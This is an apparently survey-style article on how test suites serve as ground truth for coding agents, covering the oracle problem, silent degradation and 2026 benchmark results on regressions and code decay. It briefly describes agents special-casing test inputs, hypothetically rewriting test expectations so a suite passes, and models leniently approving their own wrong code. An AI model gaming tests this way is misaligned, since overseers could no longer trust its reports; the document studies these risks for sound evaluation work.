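# Test suites as ground truth for coding agents: silent degradation, and how tests should constrain edits

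## What does a test suite tell a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it reports that its task is finished. Programmers use agents to fix bugs and add features. A test suite is a set of programs that run the code and compare its behavior with what someone expects. Programmers were writing test suites long before language models existed, mostly to catch their own mistakes. A suite also gives an agent feedback while it works, and is often the best evidence that a change did what the agent reported.

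### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A wrapper program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools. If the model asks to use a tool, for example to run a command, the wrapper runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the company's model, Claude, similarly stops when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context, and neither rule requires a test to pass.

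In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a login module. The agent runs the suite and sees three failures. It reads the module and the test file, edits the module, and reruns the suite. All three tests now pass, so the agent reports the bug as fixed and stops. The agent learned from the test results that something was wrong and, later, that it could stop. Without them, it could still have read and edited the module and reported the bug as fixed.

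### Pass, fail and the error message

Suppose an online shop has a function `shipping(total)` that returns the delivery charge: 0 if the order total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise. One test for it might be `assert shipping(20) == 5`. Computer Things' *Oracle Testing* (2020) separates the two steps in such a test, which calls the function on an example and then compares the output with an expected value. A program can generate the call, but the expected value of 5 has to come from somebody who knows what the shop charges.

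A test returns a single pass (P) or fail (F). *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents write tests for reported bugs, defines exec(*s*, *R*) as the result of running a test *s* on a codebase *R*, which is F whenever running the test throws an error and P otherwise. A failed comparison, a crash in the code and a typo in the test itself all throw errors, so a fail alone does not locate the fault.

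When a test fails, the error message helps narrow down what went wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces a failure whose output gives the test file, the line, and the name of a function that the test tried to import and could not find. An agent with that message in its prompt has a good idea of what to do next. A pass gives no such detail and means only that the test's comparisons held on the inputs somebody chose.

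### Running the suite before and after a change

Tests are more informative when the agent, or whoever grades it, runs them before and after a change. A fail-to-pass test checks the new behaviour. It fails on the original codebase *R* and passes on *R* ∘ *X*, the codebase with change *X* applied, so exec(*s*, *R*) = F and exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = P for a test *s*. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and checks that the change hasn't broken old behaviour.

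Say the shop decides that members get free delivery. The test `shipping(20, member=True) == 0` fails today because the function doesn't handle membership, and it must pass after the agent's change. The old test `shipping(20) == 5` passes today and must still pass afterwards. If it fails, and the shop still wants to charge non-members 5, the agent has caused a regression, meaning it has broken behaviour that worked before.

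SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, grades in this way. Its tasks are bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the developers' fix and the tests they submitted with it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent receives the report and the codebase but not those tests, and that an edit counts as a solution only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and no usable fix at all count equally as failures.

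A coding agent can read and run visible tests while it works, but it cannot see the hidden tests used for grading. Error messages from visible tests guide the agent, but the tests also reveal the expected answers, so an agent could write code that recognises a test's input instead of solving the general problem (special-casing). A hidden test gives the agent no guidance, so passing it is better evidence that the code solves the general problem.

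Coverage is the share of code that runs during the tests, whether or not anything checks the results. People often use it to measure how thorough a suite is, but figures from Mündler and colleagues suggest some caution, because tests can run most of the faulty code without detecting the bug. In the projects they studied, the existing suites ran, on average, 70% of the lines that the developers' fix changed. Yet the average number of existing tests that failed before the fix and passed after it (fail-to-pass tests) was 0.0. The way the bugs were sampled partly explains this, since users would seldom have had the chance to report a bug that the existing tests detected. Developers typically added about three tests with each fix, of which about two were fail-to-pass.

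### Where the expected result comes from

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the expected result, such as a person's assertion, a specification or another program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys the field from 1978, when William Howden introduced the term. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. Decades of work have made it easy to generate inputs automatically, but the harder part remains, according to the survey, because a person often still has to judge each output. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described an extreme case, which she called non-testable programs. People write these programs because they don't know the answer, so they have nothing to compare the output with.

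The survey's definitions are useful for thinking about agents. An oracle *D* accepts or rejects a piece of behaviour *a*. Behind it stands an ideal oracle *G*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right:

*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

and complete if it accepts everything that is right:

*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

When soundness fails, the suite can accept a wrong change, which is a false pass. When completeness fails, it rejects correct changes. Barr and colleagues add that nobody can know *G* except in the most trivial cases, so "ground truth" for a coding agent is at best shorthand for a test suite that people have decided to trust.

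*D* is also a partial function, so it gives no verdict on some behaviour. A suite that tests the shipping function at 20 and at 80 doesn't check it at 50. Anyone who reads a passing run as proof that the function works is assuming that it also works for the untested inputs.

One oracle, which the survey calls implicit, requires almost no work from an agent. A crash is nearly always an error, whatever the program is for, so running the code will expose some faults, but not a wrong delivery charge.

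Even with a perfect oracle, a program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a single computer component, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

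Taken literally, the dictum is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by testing all of them, and that even with infinitely many inputs, a test settles whether the function is correct for the ones it tried. Most functions that an agent edits have too many inputs to test them all, but a passing suite does show that the code is correct for the inputs it tests.

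### Three conditions for authority

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls an oracle "authoritative" only if it is always correct, and hardly any test suite meets that standard. A weaker standard is more practical. An agent should defer to a suite if the suite's expectations come from outside the agent and track the behaviour people intend, and if the agent cannot rewrite them by itself.

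An outside source is useful because an agent that misunderstands a requirement can repeat the mistake in its own tests. An agent that takes "free delivery from 50" to mean "above 50" will write that reading into the function. If it then writes its own test (a self-test), it will probably use the same reading there. The test then passes, which shows only that the function matches the agent's reading of the requirement.

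A test's expectations must also match the intended behaviour, because a source independent of the agent can still be wrong. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI found a task whose example output began with one space while the hidden test required two. A model that followed the example exactly would fail the test.

The login module example in Anthropic's documentation also shows how an agent could get tests to pass by rewriting them. The agent had read the module and its test file, and it had a tool for editing files. It repaired the module, but if it had changed the expected values in the test file instead, the second run would also have passed, and the closing message could have been identical.

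Most projects rely on tests that their own developers wrote. These come from outside the agent as long as people wrote them, and they usually reflect what somebody wanted, but they also preserve accidental behavior. Barr and colleagues point out that regression testing implicitly assumes that everything the previous version of the program does is correct. When requirements change, the old and new expectations conflict on at least one input, and one of them has to be dropped. This may partly explain why, in Mündler and colleagues' data, an average of 1.5 existing tests went from pass to fail under the developers' own accepted fix, though unreliable tests could account for some of those failures. Developers' tests do worst on the third condition, because they normally sit in the same folder tree that the agent edits.

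A published conformance suite, which checks whether a program follows a standard such as a network protocol, is more independent because neither the agent nor the project's developers chose its expected results. The survey describes one way to build such a suite, which is to model the standard as a set of states with transitions between them. Each test takes its input from a path through the model and its expected result from the model's output along that path. Using a fresh copy of the suite before each run undoes any tampering with the local one. However, the suite can only check what the standard covers, which excludes rules specific to one project, such as a shop's delivery charges. Specifications are also abstract and can leave out behaviour that matters, and matching their terms to a program's concrete output may take extra work.

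The remaining option is a reference program, a second implementation that people already trust. Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, runs the agent's code and the trusted code on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to write expected values by hand, so it is practical to test many inputs. When Jain's system translated Zopfli, a compression library of about 3,000 lines, from C into Rust, it checked the translation against the original on a million inputs. This works well for translating or speeding up code, where the behaviour should stay the same. However, matching the original also means reproducing its bugs, and the method cannot test a new feature, because there the two programs should differ. The reference must not be the same agent's work, and it should run from a place that the agent cannot write to.

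The choice depends on the task, and for ordinary software there is often only one option. The shop, for example, has no standard to conform to and no second copy of its checkout code. It has only its developers' tests, which are the easiest of the three for an agent to alter.

### A green suite and a wrong charge

Suppose the shop's tests meet all three conditions: the developers wrote them, the expected values are right, and the agent doesn't have permission to edit them. The two tests, `shipping(20) == 5` and `shipping(80) == 0`, together run every line of the function, so coverage is 100%.

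An agent, tidying the code while it works on something else, changes `total >= 50` to `total > 50`.

| Order total | Charge before the edit | Charge after the edit | Test at this value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | no |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Both tests pass before the edit and both pass after it. The agent reports, truthfully, that the suite is green. A customer whose order comes to exactly 50 now pays 5 for delivery that used to be free. Authority did not help here, because it concerns whether the suite's verdicts deserve trust, and at 50 the suite had no verdict to give. Nor did coverage, since the line with the comparison ran in both tests. A third test, `shipping(50) == 0`, would have caught the change at once. (Testers sometimes plant small faults like this one on purpose and count how many make a test fail; the share is the suite's mutation score.)

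Silent degradation is wrong or lost behaviour of this kind that builds up while no check reports it. It builds up because the next agent to open the file finds `total > 50` and has no reason to doubt it. If asked to improve the tests, that agent may well run the function at 50, see a 5 and write `shipping(50) == 5`. The defect is now an inherited failure, one that an earlier change left behind and the next change starts from, and correcting it would make a test fail.

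Dijkstra reasoned that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like *p*ᴺ. The same formula gives a rough estimate for unchecked edits, assuming that their errors are independent and nobody repairs them. An agent that gets 99% of its edits right would leave the program undamaged after 100 edits only about 37% of the time.

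## Does agent-written code get worse when nothing checks it?

The 37% estimate for 100 unchecked edits doesn't show what the damage looks like or whether one defect makes the next more likely. In several 2026 experiments that address these questions, agents built on their own earlier changes without seeing the grading tests. The programs got worse, and most of the measured loss came from defects that the agents left unrepaired and then built on. There is less evidence that agents' code is in itself harder to change.

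### Three kinds of decline

The shop's delivery function could get worse if an agent adds free delivery for members and gets the rule wrong from the start. If no test detects the mistake, it becomes an inherited failure. An agent could also cause a regression, as with the change from `>=` to `>`, which becomes an inherited failure too if nobody repairs it.

Structural decay leaves every charge correct but makes the code harder to change. After a dozen requests, the function might contain nested conditions for members, heavy parcels and sales, with the threshold of 50 copied into four places. An agent asked to raise it to 60 would have to find all four.

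Running a test of the affected behaviour would reveal an inherited failure or a regression, but no test of the delivery charges would reveal structural decay. How much a test suite can help therefore depends on which kind of decline does the most harm.

### The same task from two starting points

An agent that does badly on the third task in a series may have inherited poor code, or the third task may just be harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, to distinguish between these explanations. It contains 100 episodes from the histories of 50 open-source Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes, such as bug fixes or new features, in the order the developers made them. For each change, the agent receives a short instruction and edits the code, and hidden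 tests grade the result. Every task begins in a fresh session, so only the code carries over.

The agent does the second and third tasks twice. In one run it starts from code with the developers' versions of the earlier changes, and in the other from code with its own. The instruction, the model and the tests are the same in both runs, so task difficulty cannot explain a difference in results.

Pan and colleagues also replayed the developers' patches in order and kept an episode only if the tests from earlier tasks still passed, except for a few tests they retired because a later change deliberately made them obsolete. So if an old test fails after an agent's edits, the cause is the agent's code, not a contradiction between the tests.

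Five agent systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 7.2. All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, where the code contained two of the agent's earlier changes instead of one. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance variation probably doesn't explain the loss.

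The gap widens to 14.0 points when the agent must solve the new task and also keep all the earlier tests passing. Agents did this 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% of the time when they started from their own. No combination kept all three tasks working in more than 24% of episodes.

Part of that 14.0 comes from how the standard counts failures. If the code already fails a test from the first task and the agent doesn't fix that failure, the second task counts as failed no matter how well the agent does it. This doesn't affect the 5.6-point figure, which depends only on the tests for the new task.

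### Messy code or inherited failures?

Pairing the runs shows that the inherited code causes the loss, but not what is wrong with that code. Pan and colleagues therefore split the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. When it did, the loss should disappear if inherited failures are the problem, but remain if agents write code that is hard to build on.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass afterwards, from developers' code | All tests pass afterwards, from agent's code | Change in success on the new task alone |
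|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that an earlier change had already solved, or where they could not check whether one had. Under the stricter standard, agents did 2.7 points better when starting from their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1, which allows for a disadvantage of at most about half a point in these cases.

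Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already contained failures. Agents almost never repaired these inherited failures, and they also did worse on the new task. One agent had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from a string. It split the text into lines, which dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let a related part of the program accept strings too. The same agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the line-splitting and failed again.

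Inherited failures were this common largely because agents often got the first task wrong. On average, they solved it in 43% of the runs that carried their own code forward, so more than half of the second tasks began with a defect. Agents could run any tests they found in the project, but they weren't shown the hidden tests or told that the previous task had failed. The experiment therefore measures what happens when failures go unreported. In a project that adds each task's tests to its suite, the next agent could have seen those tests.

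The two-thirds figure probably overstates how often the code misbehaved. In 26% of the inherited failures, the tests required a name or function signature that the agent's code did not have, so a working function could fail just because the agent and the developers had chosen different names. In another 28%, the agent had produced no valid change. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and 9% could not be classified. Name mismatches do not explain the whole effect, however. When agents started from code that ran but gave wrong results, they solved the new task 4.4 points less often than when they started from the developers' code.

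The evidence about messy code covers a narrower range of cases. The median project had only 1,744 lines of Python, and the median developer patch changed 17, so structural decay had little room to build up. The cases where the agent's code passed were also easier, since agents starting from the developers' code succeeded in 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the others. Messy code might do more harm on hard tasks in large projects, but that harm would be harder to observe because agents would produce passing code less often.

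### A gap that remains when the tests pass

A second experiment found that agents do worse on agent-written code than on human-written code, even when the agent-written code passes the existing tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a framework called CodeThread to split a benchmark task into two steps. They first delete the bodies of the functions involved in the task and have an agent rewrite them. They keep the rewrite only if it passes all the tests of old behaviour and still fails the tests for the original task, so that the agent has restored the functions without solving the task early. An agent then attempts the original task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the human-written ones.

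Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and tested four models. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger edits. One combination was tied, and agents did better on agent code in three, although the largest of those gains came from only 16 tasks. Across all models, agents succeeded with only one version of the code in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of those it was the human version.

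Patel and colleagues then looked for properties of the code that predicted whether the human or the agent version would do better. Standard measures of the rewritten functions' length and complexity did not predict this. The clearest predictor was a change in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently substitutes a default. With such a change, the odds that only the human version succeeded were 1.83 times as high. The statistical model explained little of the variation, though, and a language model that traced individual failures attributed only about a fifth of them to these changes.

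This seems to contradict SWE-Maintain, where the disadvantage disappeared once the earlier tests passed. One difference is that CodeThread always makes the agent edit code that an agent has just rewritten, whereas only 61% of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain involve a file that an earlier task also changed. Models may also have seen the developers' code in training, which would favour the human version. Pan and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiment, and it applies at least as much to CodeThread, whose tasks come from published benchmarks.

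The results are also more similar than they look, because input handling affects what the code does, not how tidy it is. The rewritten functions passed the old tests but differed from the originals on inputs those tests didn't cover, much as the shop's tests didn't cover an order of 50. The follow-on task then exposed the difference. On this reading, CodeThread's clearest signal is a set of defects that the suite could not detect, which is closer to an inherited failure than to structural decay. Passing the earlier tests is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct when those tests are less thorough.

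SWE-Maintain contains a similar case, in which an agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developers defined replacements for some outdated names once for the whole file, while the agent fixed only the places its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Code added to the project later relied on the replacement names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in the agent's version, in code unrelated to the task at hand.

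### Breaking what used to work

Agents also break working code when they start from a clean program. The developers' code in SWE-Maintain passes every earlier test, so any failure of those tests after an agent's edit is a regression caused by that edit. Starting from this code, agents solved the new task about 46% of the time, but solved it without breaking any earlier test only about 34% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the edits that solved the new task therefore broke something that an earlier task had established.

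*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents over longer stretches of development. Each of its 100 tasks starts at one point in a real project's history and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 saved changes ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them.

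Chen and colleagues counted how often a model got through a whole task without breaking a passing test. Of the 20 models they tried, most did so in less than 25% of tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did it in more than half. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, counted regressions over series of 20 requests, and a passing test broke in 23% to 43% of them, depending on the model.

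The SWE-CI measure is strict because one broken test in any round counts as a regression, even if the agent repairs it in the next. A model that used all 20 rounds and had a 7% chance of breaking something in each would finish without a regression only about a quarter of the time. There is no figure for how often the developers broke their own tests over the same period. Chen and colleagues let the programmer agent read the tests but not run them, so their result describes agents that edit without checking. An agent that reran the suite after each edit might well do better.

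It is less clear whether regressions become more frequent as a project goes on. They did for only 12 of the 20 models. For 11 of the 20, each regression affected a smaller share of the tests in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that models meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which would produce more frequent but smaller regressions.

### Code that becomes harder to change

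*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of structural decay. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, with 196 steps in total. For each problem, the agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program to a specification. At each later step, it receives a new specification and has to extend its own program. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later adds other languages and searches based on code structure. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses how to organise it.

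Orlanski and colleagues measured "erosion", the extent to which a program's complexity collects in a few functions. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the separate paths through a function and rises with every `if`. They then give each function *f* a mass that also reflects its number of lines (SLOC):

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity is above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 12 has a mass of 120, and a 25-line function with a complexity of 3 has a mass of 15. A program with one of the large functions and eight of the small ones has an erosion of 120/240, or 50%. A separate measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

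Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. It wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when one shared helper function would have been enough. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that in every configuration tested, agents' reuse of their own earlier functions fell by 8 to 24 points between the second request and the last, and more of the programs came to contain functions that the agent had written twice.

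Human code decays as well, but more slowly. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose over the histories of 53% of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. The comparison is loose because the projects were maintained, while the agents' programs were small and written from scratch in a few sessions. Chen and colleagues compared agents' code with developers' code on tasks where both had succeeded. The code from all 20 models scored worse than the developers' code on an index of maintainability that takes complexity into account, although the code from 15 of them followed surface conventions such as line length better.

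So far, structural decay shows up more in higher costs than in failed tests. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, no agent completed any of the 36 problems, and the best passed all the tests at only 14.8% of steps. But erosion at one step had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018) and only a weak correlation with the next step's cost (0.167). Program length was a better predictor of both, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start of a problem and its end.

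Pan and colleagues similarly found that none of six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, was reliably linked to failure on the next task. But they had only 36 such failures, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Asking for better code helps up to a point. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, and average erosion fell by between 34% and 58%. In most cases the code started out better but still deteriorated from step to step. The share of steps at which every test passed also fell, by 2.4 percentage points on average.

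### Do the errors simply multiply?

By Dijkstra's formula, a long piece of work fails more often than a short one even if nothing gets worse along the way. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent with an 80% chance of making each of four independent repairs. It will complete all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. A 41% success rate would therefore be no sign of decline, but a rate of 10% would need some further explanation.

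Peng and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference. First, test the agent on each stage separately, starting from a state in which the earlier stages are complete, to get its chance of success *q*ᵢ at stage *i*. The product of these chances is the success rate to expect for the whole:

*P*(expected) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The next step is to have the agent do the whole task in one go and compare the results. The "horizon residual" is the natural logarithm of *P*(expected)/*P*(observed). It is zero if multiplication explains everything, and ln(0.41/0.10) ≈ 1.41 in the example. A positive residual does not identify the cause, which might be damaged code, a long and distracting conversation, or something else. *Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper that proposes this test without running it.

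*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough comparison. The researchers gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, with nearly all chains three bugs long. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each started from correct code, and 36.5% when they built on their own earlier fixes.

Multiplying success rates lowers the chance of fixing all three bugs, but it can't explain that drop, because each bug here is scored separately. It can't explain the 5.6-point loss in SWE-Maintain for the same reason. The later bugs weren't harder either. When GPT-5.5 started from correct code, it fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. When it built on its own fixes, those rates were 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2%. Some of this decline may come from the grading. The tests of old behaviour for one bug can include the tests that developers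 added for the previous bug, so an earlier failure could be counted again.

For whole chains, however, nearly all of the failure comes from having to fix every bug, rather than from building on earlier fixes. Agents that started each bug from correct code fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains, close to the 20.4% expected from multiplying the success rates on individual bugs (0.589³). Agents that built on their own fixes did so in 17.0% of chains, a log difference of only ln(20.0/17.0) ≈ 0.16.

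The two results are consistent because an agent completes a chain only if it fixes every bug, so in a completed chain it never had to build on a failed fix. Inherited failures occur only in chains that the agent can no longer complete, so they lower the score on later bugs but not the number of completed chains. Cuadron and Gupta found much the same over 20 requests, where multiplying the success rates of single requests reproduces the share of series that agents finish without a mistake.

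Other benchmarks show wider gaps that are harder to interpret. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents work through successive stages of a project's development. According to Peng and colleagues, agents scored about 80% or more when each stage began from the developers' code, but at best 38% when they built on their own code. Nobody has combined the scores from the separate stages to predict a score for the whole sequence, so it is unclear how much of the gap exceeds what we would expect from multiplying the success rates of the individual stages.

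Multiplying the success rates of individual edits gives a reasonable estimate of the chance that a program is still free of defects. If each edit has a 99% success rate, that chance is about 37% after 100 edits. But the 99% rate no longer applies to edits that depend on an unrepaired defect, so damaged programs are likely to end up with more defects than the formula implies.

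## Do agents do better with tests than with their own judgement?

A coding agent can discover a defect from a failing test or by rereading its own code. Rereading would save someone from writing the test, but in most experiments since 2023, tests have worked better. Models have judged finished code poorly, including their own, and even being told only that a hidden test failed has helped them. But the size of the benefit depends on how much detail the failure message contains, and agents that can read the tests often predict the results well without running them.

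### Self-correction in 2023

The first experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The experimental designs are still useful because they separate noticing a mistake from locating it and fixing it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again. The models replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than they fixed mistakes. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on the maths problems, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

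The same procedure worked when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-4 then reached 97.5% on the maths problems, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Part of this gain is automatic, because a model that stops at the right answer can't change it to a wrong one. A test suite gives a coding agent the same protection, because the agent can stop editing once the tests pass.

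Debate between several copies of a model did not make up for the lack of a known correct answer. With nine responses each, debate solved 83.0% of the maths problems and a simple majority vote solved 88.2%.

For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from a Google model, on tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified that step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. People without special training agreed with one another almost perfectly on the same kind of question. When the researchers gave a model the location of the mistake, its results improved on all five tasks. A failing test usually gives an agent less information than the exact location of a mistake.

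A model can also get feedback on its code by running it. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), models wrote a program, explained it in plain language, and revised it if the explanation or a test revealed a problem. This improved accuracy by 2% to 3% on database queries, where the models had no tests but could see what a query returned, and by up to 12% on Python tasks with tests. Translating C++ into Python allows a closer comparison, because both methods were used on the same task. Explanation alone added 2% to 3%, and explanation with tests added up to 12%. However, the models saw all ten tests for each translation in advance, so some may have satisfied the tests without translating the program correctly.

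Repair also uses computation that a model could have used to write another program from scratch. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts at equal numbers of programs, using a full set of tests to pick out any program that worked. Repair improved GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems by at most 8% over fresh attempts, and in some set-ups it lowered the rate. Ten first drafts with one repair each passed 1.05 times as often as the same total number of fresh programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each passed 0.97 times as often.

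Poor explanations of what had gone wrong limited GPT-4's repairs. When GPT-4 explained each failure itself before repairing the program, 33.3% of the repairs passed, compared with 52.6% when human programmers wrote the explanations. The test results were the same in both conditions, so the programmers had learned more from them.

### Twenty requests without feedback

BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, tests current agents on longer pieces of work. Each of its 280 chains is a series of 20 consecutive changes from the history of one of 140 open-source Python projects. A language model turned each change into a request by writing instructions from the tests that the developers had added, and models from three families had to agree that the instructions covered what the tests required. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, edits the code left from the previous request,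 and submits when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests then check the new request and all the earlier ones, but the agent never learns the result. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

A chain counts as complete if the final program passes every hidden test. On average, agents completed 51% of chains, with Claude Opus 4.8 lowest at 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 highest at 67%. In only 39% of attempts, the agent got every request right at the time and never broke a passing test.

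The quality of agents' code explains little of this. Cuadron and Gupta had agents attempt the same request starting from the developers' code and from their own code, which they had retried until it passed the hidden tests. All ten models succeeded more than 90% of the time from either starting point. Success rates averaged 1 percentage point higher with the developers' code, which agrees with the SWE-Maintain result that the disadvantage of agent code disappears once it passes the earlier tests. However, these comparisons cover the easier projects. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects were excluded because the agent never produced a passing version to start from.

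Agents failed more often after a miss, which is a request that the agent submitted as finished but that failed the hidden tests. Across the five models tested, the next request failed its own tests in 22% to 30% of cases after a miss, compared with 4% to 17% after a request that passed. The gap exists partly because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. To account for this, three of the models also attempted the same requests starting from the developers' code, and they failed 9, 15 and 19 percentage points less often. For Claude Fable 5, the model with the 9-point difference, the interval runs from −2 to 20, so its result alone does not rule out chance.

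Agents rarely found these mistakes later. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain passed again at a later request. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but the miss rate after a passing run of the tests available to them was 8.3%, barely below the overall rate of 8.6%.

In one chain, a reasonable judgement by GPT-5.6 broke its earlier work. The agent had added three decorators, which are labels written above a function, to register functions as commands. The next request, in a new conversation, was to let programmers combine all three on one function. The agent checked the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators dated from the latest change. It concluded that nothing depended on them, so it redesigned them. The combined form worked and the project's tests passed, but two of the decorators no longer met the previous request's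 requirement that they register a command when used alone. Two hidden tests failed for the rest of the chain.

The agent would probably have noticed if those two tests had been in the project. Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of visible tests by running their comparison of developers' and agents' code twice, once with the tests from all earlier requests in the project and once with those tests hidden. The tests for the new request stayed hidden both times. For the two models with clean runs in both versions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, visible tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 percentage points, whether the agent built on developers' or agents' code. These models failed only about 5% to 7% of the time without the tests, so the visible tests prevented more than half of their failures. Catching regressions accounts for only part of the gain, because the old tests also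 revealed names and conventions that the hidden tests for the new request relied on.

### Asking another model to review the code

A team without good tests could ask a second model to review each change. To find out how well this works, Cuadron and Gupta took, for each model, 109 requests that it had got wrong in one attempt and right in another. All ten models then judged both implementations separately, without knowing which model had written them. They could write and run their own tests but did not have the hidden ones. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

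Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Strictness did not make them more accurate. GPT-6 Astra rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one in 8.6% of pairs and, judging by its overall rates, did the opposite in about 7%. In the other 84% or so, it gave both implementations the same verdict, so its verdicts seem to have depended more on the request than on the code.

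The GPT models were also much less strict with their own work. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of the other models'. The difference was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. An agent that reviews its own change therefore has a bias toward accepting it that another model wouldn't have.

The experiment was hard for reviewers because every wrong implementation had already passed its author's checks. Reviewers could not have recognised some of them as wrong, since the hidden tests were sometimes stricter than the instructions or contradicted them. Another model reran the doubtful failures from the main experiment and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, about 17%, to such tests. Reviewers would probably do better on a random sample of changes, which would include more obvious mistakes.

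### What a failure message is worth

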